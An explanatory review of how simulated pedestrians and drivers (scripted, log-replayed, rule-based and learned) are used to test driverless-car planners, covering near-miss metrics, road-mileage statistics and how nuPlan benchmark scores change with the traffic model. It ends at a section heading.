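# Simulated people in tests of autonomous systems: scripted behaviour, agent models and how realistic they need to be

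## What is a simulated person, and why test with one?

A simulated person is software that stands in for a human when developers test an autonomous machine on a computer. Companies that build driverless cars and mobile robots test their software in virtual streets and buildings, which need pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Some simulated people follow a script or repeat movements recorded by sensors. Others follow a few simple rules or make their own decisions. The system under test is the vehicle or robot software the tester is evaluating, and its planner is the part that chooses a path and a speed.

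Most of the evidence comes from road traffic and may not apply to other settings, such as hospital corridors. Much of it concerns drivers rather than pedestrians. *The role of driver models in testing highly-automated driving* (Lemmer, Schwab and Hohmann, 2023) surveys only models of human drivers, and *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and Sax, 2024) also leaves out pedestrians. There is some work on robots. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier project that used software agents to test a robot handing objects to a factory worker.

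### One crossing, four pedestrians

Take a driverless car approaching a zebra crossing at 9 metres per second, about 20 miles per hour, with a pedestrian near the kerb.

A scripted person follows a path and speed that the tester sets before the run. For example, a pedestrian might step off the kerb, walk across at 1.4 metres per second and stop on the far side. The script may include a trigger that starts her walking when the car is, say, 25 metres away. After that she doesn't react to the car, and if it fails to brake, she walks into its path at the same pace. This is crude but exactly repeatable, so the tester can give two versions of the software the same challenge.

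In log replay, the simulated pedestrian repeats the recorded movements of a real one. Suppose the real pedestrian crossed in front of a human driver who had slowed down, and the driverless car that replaces him in the simulation arrives a second earlier. A real pedestrian would probably wait or hurry, but the replayed one moves as recorded, and the simulation registers a collision that may be the fault of the test rather than the car. Ransiek and colleagues use the term simulation drift for the growing gap between what the vehicle did in the recording and what it does in the simulation. They add that replay makes road users look more aggressive than they are, because replayed ones never give way. Replay also doesn't show the benefit of a planner that yields, because a pedestrian who waited for the human driver to pass will wait just as long when the driverless car stops for her.

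A rule-based person responds to the car by following a few hand-written rules or equations. For example, a pedestrian might cross if the car is more than four seconds away and otherwise wait. For simulated drivers, the standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an equation that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. According to Ransiek and colleagues, rule-based drivers usually keep to fixed routes and tend to be too accommodating, often stopping to avoid a collision. An equally accommodating pedestrian would never step out too late, so a planner with poor emergency braking could pass the test without ever having to brake hard.

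An agent-modelled person has perceptions, goals and a way of choosing actions. She might notice the car late because she is looking at her phone, start to cross because she is in a hurry, see that the car is not slowing, and step back. Researchers either write such a model by hand or train it on data. Trained models can capture more of the variety of real traffic, but Ransiek and colleagues warn that they may need a lot of data and computing power, and that their behaviour can be hard to explain.

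The border between rules and agents is not sharp. Chance and colleagues describe their pedestrians as agents, but one type crosses when the car comes within a set radius, which is little more than a script with a start trigger. Another type compares the pedestrians near the car and sends only the closest one into the road. For a test, the label matters less than which events in the encounter can change what the person does.

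Popular simulators typically still move other vehicles by following simple rules or replaying recorded movements, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

### Open and closed loop

In a closed-loop simulation, the tested system's actions change what it meets next. If the car slows, for example, a pedestrian may decide to cross, and the planner must then respond to a person in the road. In an open-loop simulation, the other road users' behaviour is fixed before the run begins. Lemmer and colleagues consider this good enough for testing some individual components, but conclude that to test how a car interacts with people, the simulation has to generate those people's behaviour during the run.

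Log replay is hard to classify because only part of the loop is closed. The tested car moves under its own commands, so braking changes its distance from the pedestrian and its view of her. But she repeats her recorded movements whatever the car does, and for that reason Lemmer and colleagues class replay as open-loop. This seems the right classification for judging an interaction.

The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. Lemmer and colleagues describe a method in which a human drives a real car while the automated system runs on board without controlling anything. An internal simulation models what the system would have done in the surrounding traffic. This works for a few seconds, but over a longer period the system's choices diverge from the driver's and the simulated scene no longer matches the real street, so the method needs a way to realign the two.

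### Variability, reactivity and adaptation

People who ask for more lifelike pedestrians may want variability, reactivity or adaptation. Variability means that runs differ from one another. Reactivity means that the pedestrian responds to the car within an encounter. Adaptation means that the pedestrian's behaviour changes over many encounters.

A model can have one of these without the others. The simplest pedestrians that Chance and colleagues tested choose at random, at every step, whether to stand still or move forward, backward, left or right. Their behaviour varies greatly between runs, but the car has no influence on it. The pedestrian with the four-second rule reacts to the car, but she does the same thing every time in the same situation. Neither kind of pedestrian learns from earlier encounters, so neither would grow bolder after meeting fifty driverless cars that all stopped.

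A test can include random variation and still be repeatable. Chance and colleagues chose the pedestrians' starting positions at random but fixed the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that they could compare different behaviours from the same starting positions.

Real people show all three properties (reactivity, variability and adaptation), sometimes in one small experiment. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) had ten people walk repeatedly across the track of a wheeled robot that imitated a self-driving tram, while answering trivia questions on a phone. Participants reacted to the robot's warning, stopping in 18% of encounters with one and 3% of those without. They also varied, as some consistently stopped and others ignored the robot whatever it did. A simulated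 crowd in which everyone stopped 18% of the time would miss that variability. The researchers expected adaptation too, and left out the warning at random partly to keep participants from getting used to it.

### Measuring a near miss

Most encounters at a crossing end without contact, so testers need measures of danger that do not require a crash. Three are common in this field. Time to arrival is how long a road user, at its present speed, would take to reach the conflict point, where the two paths cross. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it.

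Suppose a car is 27 metres from a pedestrian's path and moving at 9 metres per second. Its time to arrival is 3.0 seconds. The pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and is 1.4 metres from the strip of road that the car will pass over, which is 2.1 metres wide. She enters the strip after 1.0 second and leaves it after 2.5 seconds. The car arrives at 3.0 seconds, so the PET is 0.5 seconds. Time to collision is undefined here because the two do not collide at these speeds.

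If she walks at 1.0 metre per second instead, she enters the strip after 1.4 seconds and would leave it after 3.5, so she would be in front of the car when it arrives. The time to collision at the start is 3.0 seconds. If the planner brakes so that the car arrives after 4.5 seconds, she is already clear and the PET is 1.0 second. This encounter needed braking to prevent a crash, yet its PET is longer than the earlier one's, so a tester who looked only at PET would rank the two the wrong way round.

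*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that an analyst can measure post-encroachment time (PET) directly from the paths after an encounter, while other measures depend on prediction. Time to collision is one of these, and it assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are. A scripted pedestrian who walks at constant speed always meets that assumption, but real pedestrians sometimes hesitate.

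The threshold for a dangerous encounter is partly a convention. *Video-to-Text Pedestrian Monitoring (VTPM)* (2024) treats a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as a slight one, and anything longer as no conflict. Chance and colleagues get a similar limit from stopping distance. They assume that a car travelling at about 9 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.33 seconds at that speed. They exclude encounters that begin closer than that because the car cannot avoid the collision.

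### Why not simply drive?

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers by putting them on real roads and counting crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the classic argument for this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a fatality. The probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, and the confidence that a clean record gives is C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

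That is the best case, with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has now driven close to the smaller figure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from IIHS, an American road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Road miles have therefore been informative about injuries, as the RAND formula would predict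 for more frequent events. They are not yet informative about deaths, because Waymo says that it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant comparison and does not report fatal crashes as a separate category.

Even a much longer record would leave two gaps. One is that the software keeps changing. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. In Sataua's article, Bryan Reimer of MIT similarly objects to Waymo's figures because the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo has a fair reason for pooling its software releases, since splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part. It evaluates each new release separately before deployment, but that evaluation cannot wait for another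 few hundred million miles. Lemmer and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 million test kilometres at €2.65 each, which comes to about €318 million for every new version.

The other gap is rare events. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, also citing an incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions. The company's safety figures cover only surface streets, so they could not have revealed this problem in advance. Waymo drives enough that many hard situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, come up regularly, which narrows the gap. But its whole record contains only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, far fewer than the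 93 or so that human drivers would have had, and seven cases provide little evidence of how such encounters go wrong.

A tester can simulate the encounter at the crossing ten thousand times for every new release without anyone getting hurt. Lemmer and colleagues estimate that simulating 120 million kilometres would take about 14 weeks with 100 simulations running in parallel at ten times real time. But they also stress that the results can't support a sound argument unless the simulated road users behave like real ones.

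Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Once the simulated car does something the original driver didn't, someone has to decide whether the other driver reacts or carries on as before, and the percentage avoided depends on that decision.

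## Why are scripted and rule-based people too predictable?

A simulated person is easy to predict when only a few things in the encounter can change what they do. Testers often want this because it makes tests repeatable, but it can also make the results misleading. A car may pass only because its planner, or the engineers who tuned it, can count on the person always responding the same way. It may also fail because the person didn't respond as almost any human would have.

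### Scripts and dummies

A scripted pedestrian responds only to the condition that starts her walk. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one in *AETHER*, a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recorded drives. She sets off when the car's time to collision falls below four seconds, then walks at constant speed. They put her and several alternatives in front of cars that held their speed, accelerated, braked late or yielded early. When the car yielded, she never set off any sooner, whereas a pedestrian with a decision model did so in 92% of cases. She also set off in response to a car that was on a parallel road and was never going to reach her. No car hit her in any of these tests, so an absence of collisions does not show that a simulated pedestrian behaves like a person.

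On a test track, the scripted person is a dummy, which perceives nothing. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) tested an automated car with dummies on a French proving ground. Several of their tests matched those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In a test of their own design, the dummy walked beside the road, stopped, turned its jointed head towards the car and crossed. The car used the turned face as a signal to brake, which helped it respond sooner.

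A look is a sensible signal, since people often look before they cross. But in this test the dummy always crossed after looking, while a real pedestrian may look at a car and decide to wait. Software tuned to this dummy might also react too late to someone who steps out while staring at her phone. The cyclist dummies required even less anticipation. They kept to their course, so the car only had to detect them and keep a safe distance.

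Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that strict control and low variability make it easy for manufacturers to optimise a car for the test scenarios, which leaves its performance in real traffic unknown. They add that any test method, including simulation, is vulnerable to this overfitting if developers know the conditions beforehand. Varying the dummy's speed and starting point would make overfitting harder, but the tests would still not include a pedestrian who changes her mind halfway across the road.

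### Replayed people and false collisions

Log replay produces much richer movement than a script because the simulated person repeats what a real person did. But a replayed person perceives nothing, and the typical result is a collision from behind.

Suppose a recording shows a human driver stopping with his front bumper at a stop line, and the driver behind stopping three metres from his rear bumper. In the simulation, a driverless car of the same length replaces the first car and stops five metres before the line to leave more room for a pedestrian. The car behind still drives to its recorded stopping point, which is now two metres inside the driverless car. The simulation registers a crash and gives the more cautious planner a worse score.

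*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested one planner in replayed traffic, which could not react to the tested car, and then among simulated drivers that could. These drivers were controlled by a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of recorded driving. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2. Some of the 60 were false alarms, in which the tested car was merely a little slower than the recorded one, but others revealed a real fault, in which the tested car had failed to start at a green light.

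Replay also hid a fault in the planner. The tested car was too passive in 32 cases with replayed traffic and in 124 with reactive drivers, a bigger increase than the missing rear collisions could explain. When the researchers looked at individual scenes, they found that the planner would not pull away at a junction while the cars around it stood still, because it had learned in training to treat their movement as its cue to go. Replayed cars always moved off on time, so the cue was always there. The figure of 124 needs some caution because the simulated drivers had the same habit, and some of these cases may be two systems trained by imitation, each waiting for the other to move.

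Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with four planners and 656 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair began from the same scene, but the surrounding cars repeated the recording in one run and could react in the other. A reactive car followed its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, braked according to the IDM, and later caught up with its original timetable. There were 195 collisions that were not the planner's fault with replayed traffic and 9 with reactive traffic. In 98% of those replay collisions, the tested car was hit from behind. Only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car, so sudden stops were not the main cause. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance.

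These counts are less reliable than they look. The researchers did not blame the tested car whenever a faster vehicle hit it from behind, but Bergamini and colleagues' green-light cases suggest that the planner may have caused some of the 195. The 9 may also be too few, because the IDM is designed to avoid crashes. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

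*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what its car would have done if a test driver had not taken over from the software. In the first simulation, everyone else moves as recorded. The simulated car may then overlap with the one behind because the real driver behind never had to slow down. In such cases, Waymo also simulates that driver's behaviour.

Simulated pedestrians often repeat recorded movements even when the cars around them can react. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In its reactive mode, only the cars respond. The benchmark replays pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Li and colleagues also replayed the recorded pedestrians in their comparison of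 traffic. In either test, a pedestrian will walk into the side of the driverless car if it stops across her recorded path.

### Pedestrians moved by forces

A pedestrian who follows rules can at least get out of the way. The best-known rules for walking are the social force model. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described a person's movement as if forces were pushing and pulling on her. Leaving out a cap on her speed, the model is:

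acceleration = (v⁰ − v)/τ + pushes from people and walls + pulls from attractions + random variation

Here v is her present velocity, v⁰ is the velocity she wants, and τ is roughly the time she takes to return to it after a disturbance, which Helbing and Molnár set at 0.5 seconds. With their values, the push from someone standing in her way falls from about 0.95 m/s² at a distance of 0.6 metres to only 0.25 m/s² at one metre. People outside her 200-degree field of view have half the effect.

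Simulated crowds of this kind form lanes in a corridor and take turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do, although no simulated person plans it. Each simulated pedestrian detects where walls and other people are and how those people are moving. It can speed up, slow down and swerve, but it cannot stand at the kerb and judge whether a car will give way.

The original model contains no cars. Helbing and Molnár meant it for standard situations, in which people react automatically and are "well predictable". They suggested models of decision-making for complex or new situations, and meeting a driverless car for the first time seems to be one of these.

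Later researchers added a force that pushes pedestrians away from vehicles. It acts when the car is already close, which is late for a pedestrian to start deciding whether to cross. In Li and colleagues' crossing tests, pedestrians simulated with a plain social-force model collided in 22.5% of encounters, and adding a method that steers them away from predicted collisions reduced this to 10%. But Li and colleagues set up these comparison models themselves, and the plain one seems to have done little more than guide pedestrians along their paths, so the figures are weak evidence against a carefully tuned social-force model.

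CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has its own pedestrian controller. The tester gives each pedestrian a destination and a top speed, and the controller moves it there over a map of walkable ground, steering it around other pedestrians. The tester can also choose what share of pedestrians may cross the road. None of these settings represents hurry, distraction or what a pedestrian expects the driver to do, so a simulated pedestrian can't take a risk because it is late for a train. Li and colleagues say CARLA only partly supports pedestrians who interact with the car. Bergamini and colleagues argue more broadly that hand-coded road users in simulators such as CARLA tend to be unrealistic and rarely show enough variety.

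### The driver who always brakes

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented the IDM as a way to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It consists of two formulas:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The upper formula gives the car's acceleration. Its speed is v, the speed its driver wants is v₀, the maximum acceleration is a, and the gap to the car in front is s. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration fades as the car nears v₀. The lower formula gives s\*, the gap the driver wants. This is a minimum gap s₀, plus the distance the car covers in a chosen time T (the headway), plus an extra amount that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car is closing on the one in front. The symbol b is a comfortable braking rate.

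The driver perceives only their own speed, the gap and the closing speed, and can accelerate and brake but not steer or change lanes. They can't look away or misjudge a distance, and they always do the same thing in the same situation.

For example, a car is moving at 10 m/s and its driver wants to go at 15 m/s. The exponent δ is 4, the minimum gap is 2 metres, the headway is 1.5 seconds and the maximum acceleration is 1 m/s². The car in front has the same speed, so Δv is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 metres. If the actual gap is 20 metres, the acceleration is 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/20)², or about 0.08 m/s², so the car speeds up only very slowly.

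Now a driverless car merges 8 metres ahead, also at 10 m/s. The last term becomes (17/8)², about 4.5, and the acceleration drops to about −3.7 m/s². This firm braking starts the moment the merging car counts as the car in front. Until then, the equation includes only the old leader, so the driverless car's indicator and its drift towards the lane have no effect. A human driver might ease off on seeing the indicator, or close the gap to keep the other car out.

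If the merging car is doing only 8 m/s, the simulated driver brakes far harder. With the comfortable braking rate of 1.67 m/s² that Treiber and colleagues used, the driver brakes at about 8.8 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. When stopping behind an obstacle requires twice the comfortable rate, the simulated driver brakes at roughly four times the comfortable rate. Treiber and colleagues intended this kind of overreaction because it keeps the model free of accidents.

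A planner can exploit a simulated driver who always brakes at once and hard enough. Suppose it has to choose between waiting for a long gap and pushing into one of 8 metres. Pushing in saves time and carries almost no penalty, because the driver behind brakes, the gap opens again, and no crash appears in the results. If developers train or tune a planner in this traffic, it will tend to treat very short gaps as usable, even though a driver on a real motorway may be distracted and brake too late.

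*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) gives a calculated example of the same logic, though it is not a test of IDM traffic. A simulated car balances the speed it could gain by cutting in against the discomfort of being too close. This car cut into gaps of 12 to 23 metres in front of an automated vehicle that was sure to brake, but yielded at the same gaps to a human-driven car that would hold its speed. The two cars are too close for only a second or two if the follower brakes, but for the full ten seconds that the simulated car plans ahead if it doesn't.

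Rule-based drivers can also be so cautious that a safety test has nothing to measure. In an experiment for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a leading car braked on a script in front of an IDM follower. The two cars never collided under the default settings, because the follower kept such a large gap. The researchers therefore varied the settings from timid to aggressive, and recorded how close the cars came as well as whether they collided. Rule-based drivers can vary in this way, but someone has to decide by how much.

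IDM drivers can also yield too little. In nuPlan they follow the centre line of their lane, and the equation controls only their speed. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which proposes learned drivers as a replacement, describes a junction where the IDM car on the right always takes priority as if the tested car were not there. So an IDM driver may make room for any car that pushes in ahead but ignore one approaching from the side.

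According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), most existing benchmarks have only one reactive traffic model, so a planner that suits that model has an advantage in every scenario. This may partly explain why planners looked better among rule-based IDM drivers than among learned ones in a study cited by *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

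### What fixed rules do well

The IDM was built to model traffic flow, and it does this well. Treiber and colleagues gave it the traffic flow and speed measured at the two ends of motorway sections up to 13 kilometres long, and it reproduced the general pattern of jams in between. They had to adjust only the headway to match different kinds of jam. This is good evidence about the combined behaviour of many cars, but much weaker evidence about what one driver does in a near miss.

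A script can be enough when the question is narrow. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a pedestrian or cyclist enter the car's lane between half a second and six seconds before the car would arrive. The cars hit scripted pedestrians in 16% of runs and pedestrians with a decision model in 20%. For cyclists, the figures were 14% and 7%. The samples were small, but the results make sense, because how a person decided to enter the road hardly matters once they are half a second ahead of the car.

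Rules are also transparent, so when a rule-based pedestrian does something odd, an engineer can find the rule responsible. This is much harder with a neural network. *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (Larter, Queiroz and colleagues, 2022) took the rule-based approach further than most. Its pedestrian has a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the computer runs through at every step of the simulation. A very simple tree makes the pedestrian enter the crosswalk if the crossing light is green and wait otherwise.

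Larter and colleagues wrote three versions of the crossing decision. Cautious pedestrians don't enter the road against the signal. Bolder ones also cross on yellow if they think they can get across in time, and the boldest ignore the signal as long as no vehicle puts them in danger. A social force model then determines how the pedestrians walk. A tester can swap one version for another and know exactly what has changed.

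The researchers report that this model matched real pedestrians' decisions with an accuracy of 98% or better. That figure comes only from drone recordings of a busy Ontario intersection with traffic lights. The simulated pedestrians there picked the same crosswalk as the real ones in all 253 cases, and made the same choice to go or wait at a red or yellow light in 145 of 148. The researchers also used drone recordings of a single crosswalk without lights at a university in Ontario, but there they compared only the simulated and real paths, which differed by 1.36 metres on average.

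The 98% score is less surprising given how the test worked. Larter and colleagues replaced one recorded pedestrian at a time with a simulated one that had the same starting point, end point and average speed. Knowing the end point is usually enough to work out which crosswalk a pedestrian took. The researchers also searched by hand for the settings that best fitted each individual, so a person who had crossed on red could be replaced by a bolder simulated pedestrian. The score therefore measures how well the tree can describe behaviour the researchers had already seen. A model that failed this test would be of little use, but passing it doesn't show how well the tree would predict a stranger's behaviour.

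The figure is weaker still as evidence about unfamiliar vehicles. Every car in the evaluation repeated its recorded movements, so no simulated pedestrian met a car that did something new. The model also leaves out the gestures and changes of speed that drivers and pedestrians use to communicate. In each of the three mismatches, the real pedestrian waited through most of a red light and then crossed as soon as no more left-turning cars were in the way. Larter and colleagues point out that they could adjust the boldest version of the tree to cover this, which is possible because they had seen it happen. But if a driverless car stops ten metres short of the crosswalk and then creeps forward, the simulated pedestrian will do whatever the engineer's rule for approaching vehicles implies, and a real person might do something else.

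## Does a different model of people change the test result?

Changing the model of people often shifts a planner's score by several points out of 100, and sometimes by enough to change which planner scores highest. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the planners and road scenes the same and replace only the people around the tested car. Two research groups did this in late 2025 with nuPlan, a benchmark in which simulated drivers normally follow the IDM. They tested many of the same planners and got partly opposite results. Both groups replaced only drivers, so neither experiment measures the effect of a different pedestrian model.

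nuPlan gives each run a score from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic* (2026), a serious failure, such as causing a collision or leaving the drivable area, reduces the score for that scene to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of marks for progress, time to collision, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark then averages the scores of all the scenes. A drop of five points can therefore mean that a planner failed badly in about one more scene in twenty, or that it drove slightly worse everywhere.

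### How far the scores move

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM drivers with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Unlike an IDM driver, a SMART driver responds to all nearby traffic and can change lanes, make a U-turn or stop at the side of the road. The study ran 13 planners in both kinds of traffic with identical settings, and added the recorded human drive as a fourteenth entry.

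The first test used Val14, a set of 1,090 mostly routine scenes. Twelve of the 13 planners scored lower among SMART drivers, and the other planner's score stayed the same. Imitation-learned planners, which are neural networks trained to copy human drivers, lost 5.17 points on average. Hybrid planners, which combine a neural network with rules, lost 3.25, and rule-based planners lost 2.0.

The pattern changed on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes. Hybrid planners lost 4.75 points and rule-based planners 4.5, while imitation-learned planners lost only 2.83. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that fixed rules keep a car steady in simple traffic but work less well in tight merges and unprotected turns.

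The evidence about rule-based planners is thin because only two were included. One was the IDM, this time driving the tested car. It lost no points on the routine scenes and seven on the hard ones. The other was PDM-Closed, a much stronger planner that compares 15 ways of following its lane and assumes that everyone else will keep their present speed and direction. It lost four points on the routine scenes and two on the hard ones, which is the opposite of the pattern the researchers describe.

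The rankings also changed less than the scores. In IDM traffic, three planners tied for first place on Val14 with 93 points. In SMART traffic, CaRL, which learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, scored 90 and the other two scored 89. Leaving ties aside, only one pair of planners swapped places on Val14 and two pairs on Test14-hard. On these two sets, a team choosing a planner would have made almost the same choice in either kind of traffic, although Hagedorn and colleagues say that IDM traffic distorts rankings.

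A lower overall score did not always mean more crashes. On Val14, PDM-Closed's collision-avoidance score fell by only 0.26 points while its progress score fell by 2.77, so it mostly moved along the road more slowly. CaRL's collision-avoidance score rose slightly. PlanTF, an imitation-learned planner, lost 3.89 points on collision avoidance and almost nothing on progress. The overall scores of PDM-Closed and PlanTF fell by similar amounts (four and five points), but PlanTF's drop would matter much more to a safety engineer.

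Some scenes became easier with SMART drivers. In lane-change scenes, ten of the 13 planners scored higher, mostly by less than five points. The IDM planner gained nine points in these scenes and 12 in scenes at pick-up and drop-off areas, but lost 16 in scenes with several vehicles close by. Its average on Val14 was unchanged, so these differences were not visible there. Hagedorn and colleagues explain the gains by the fact that IDM planners and IDM traffic both ignore cars in the next lane, so a lane change can end in hard braking or a crash. A SMART driver responds to the car beside it, which removes some of these conflicts.

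The largest changes came in a small test of lane changes. It used 30 scenes from interPlan, an extension of nuPlan that adds cars to real scenes, with ten at each of three densities. At low density, CaRL's score rose from 63 to 69. At high density, it fell from 66 to 29, PlanTF fell from 74 to 42, and two other imitation-learned planners fell from 61 to zero. PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. Two planners with learned parts improved, but from low scores.

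Here the choice of traffic did change the winner. At high density, PlanTF came first among IDM drivers, and the simple IDM planner came first among SMART drivers, with 53 points. With ten scenes per density, a single failure can lower a planner's score by up to ten points, so the exact order means little. Hagedorn and colleagues say that the lane change was often impossible at this density, and that rule-based planners such as the IDM planner did comparatively well because they could avoid attempting it. They think CaRL fell so far partly because it was trained among IDM drivers.

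### One planner, two opposite results

*nuPlan-R* used diffusion-based drivers, which rely on a different kind of neural network. On Test14-hard, the two rule-based planners and the one hybrid planner scored lower among these drivers than among IDM drivers, while four of the five learned planners scored higher. The fifth, RasterModel, lost about a point. The changes were smaller on a set of randomly chosen scenes, where PDM-Closed lost one point but remained in first place and PlanTF gained six.

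The two studies disagree most clearly on PlanTF. On Test14-hard, its score fell from 59 to 58 when Hagedorn and colleagues introduced SMART drivers, but rose from 60.34 to 73.41 when *nuPlan-R* introduced diffusion-based ones. The one-point fall could easily be chance, since over 280 scenes it equals about three more scenes scoring zero instead of full marks, but the 13-point rise could not. PDM-Closed fell in both studies, by two points in one and eight in the other.

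The choice of traffic model can change which planner scores higher. In SMART traffic, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF on the hard scenes by 74 to 58, but in the diffusion-based traffic PlanTF wins by 73 to 67. *nuPlan-R* concludes that the IDM inflates the scores of rule-based planners and hides the strengths of learned ones. But Hagedorn and colleagues found that it inflates the scores of nearly all planners, and that in routine traffic it does so most for imitation-learned ones.

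Two other measures in the *nuPlan-R* study help to explain PlanTF's lead in this traffic, which came from driving well on all counts more often rather than from avoiding more major failures. PDM-Closed scored above zero, meaning it avoided every major failure, in 80.9% of the hard scenes, and PlanTF did so in nearly as many (79.4%). But PlanTF got more than half marks on every core measure in 67.3% of the scenes, compared with 46.7% for PDM-Closed.

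### Where the disagreement may come from

The planners are unlikely to be the cause. PlanTF and PDM-Closed each scored almost the same in IDM traffic in both studies, so differences in software versions or settings can explain only about a point.

The number of drivers who react is a better candidate explanation. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART to control the simulated vehicles in general. In *nuPlan-R*, the software rates each surrounding car by its distance from the tested car, relative speed and difference in heading. Only the highest-rated cars react, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. This is meant to save computing time and keep the traffic from becoming less realistic.

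As a check, researchers can score the recorded human drive as if it were a planner. The recorded drive never responds to anything, so its score drops when the surrounding cars depart from the recording. On Val14 it scores 94 when everyone else also repeats the recording, 80 among IDM drivers and 76 among SMART drivers. On Test14-hard its score falls from 69 to 64 when SMART drivers replace IDM drivers, but rises from 68.80 to 85.85 when *nuPlan-R* drivers replace IDM drivers. The *nuPlan-R* traffic evidently stays much closer to the recording.

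These scores can also be compared with scores from plain log replay, which *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists for several of the same planners on the same set of hard scenes. The arrows in the table run from IDM traffic to the new traffic.

| Planner on Test14-hard | IDM → SMART | IDM → *nuPlan-R* drivers | Log replay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75.2 → 67.3 | 65.1 |
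| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 76 → 72 | 76.1 → 67.4 | 66.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 68.8 → 75.7 | 76.0 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60.3 → 73.4 | 69.7 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 42.8 → 46.1 | 43.2 |

All five planners score within four points of their log-replay scores when tested among the *nuPlan-R* drivers. On the randomly chosen scenes, four of the five are within one point. Returning to log replay may therefore have produced much of the same change in scores as *nuPlan-R* did. That would also explain why imitation-learned planners gained, since they try to copy the recorded driver, which works best when the other cars also behave as recorded.

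This is an inference from separate papers, and another explanation is possible. If a planner drives much like the recorded human, realistic neighbours should behave much like the recorded neighbours, and a good simulation would produce a score close to the replay score. Letting every car in *nuPlan-R* react, or limiting SMART to the few cars nearest the tested one, would show which explanation is right. Neither study includes such a test.

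The driver models differ in other ways that could contribute to the disagreement, though nobody has tested whether any of them do. Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose its most probable next movement, so a given planner meets the same traffic each time it drives a scene. The diffusion-based drivers move towards a goal, and the software smooths their paths afterwards.

Both groups argue that their drivers are more realistic than the IDM, and both have some evidence. Over eight seconds, SMART drivers stayed within 0.75 metres of the recorded paths on average, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM drivers. The distribution of times to collision in the *nuPlan-R* traffic was also closer to that in the recordings. But although both models do well in comparisons with recordings, they produce opposite results for PlanTF. Neither study compares its rankings with how the planners perform on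 real roads, so there is no good basis for saying which result is right.

### Scoring rules that reward copying

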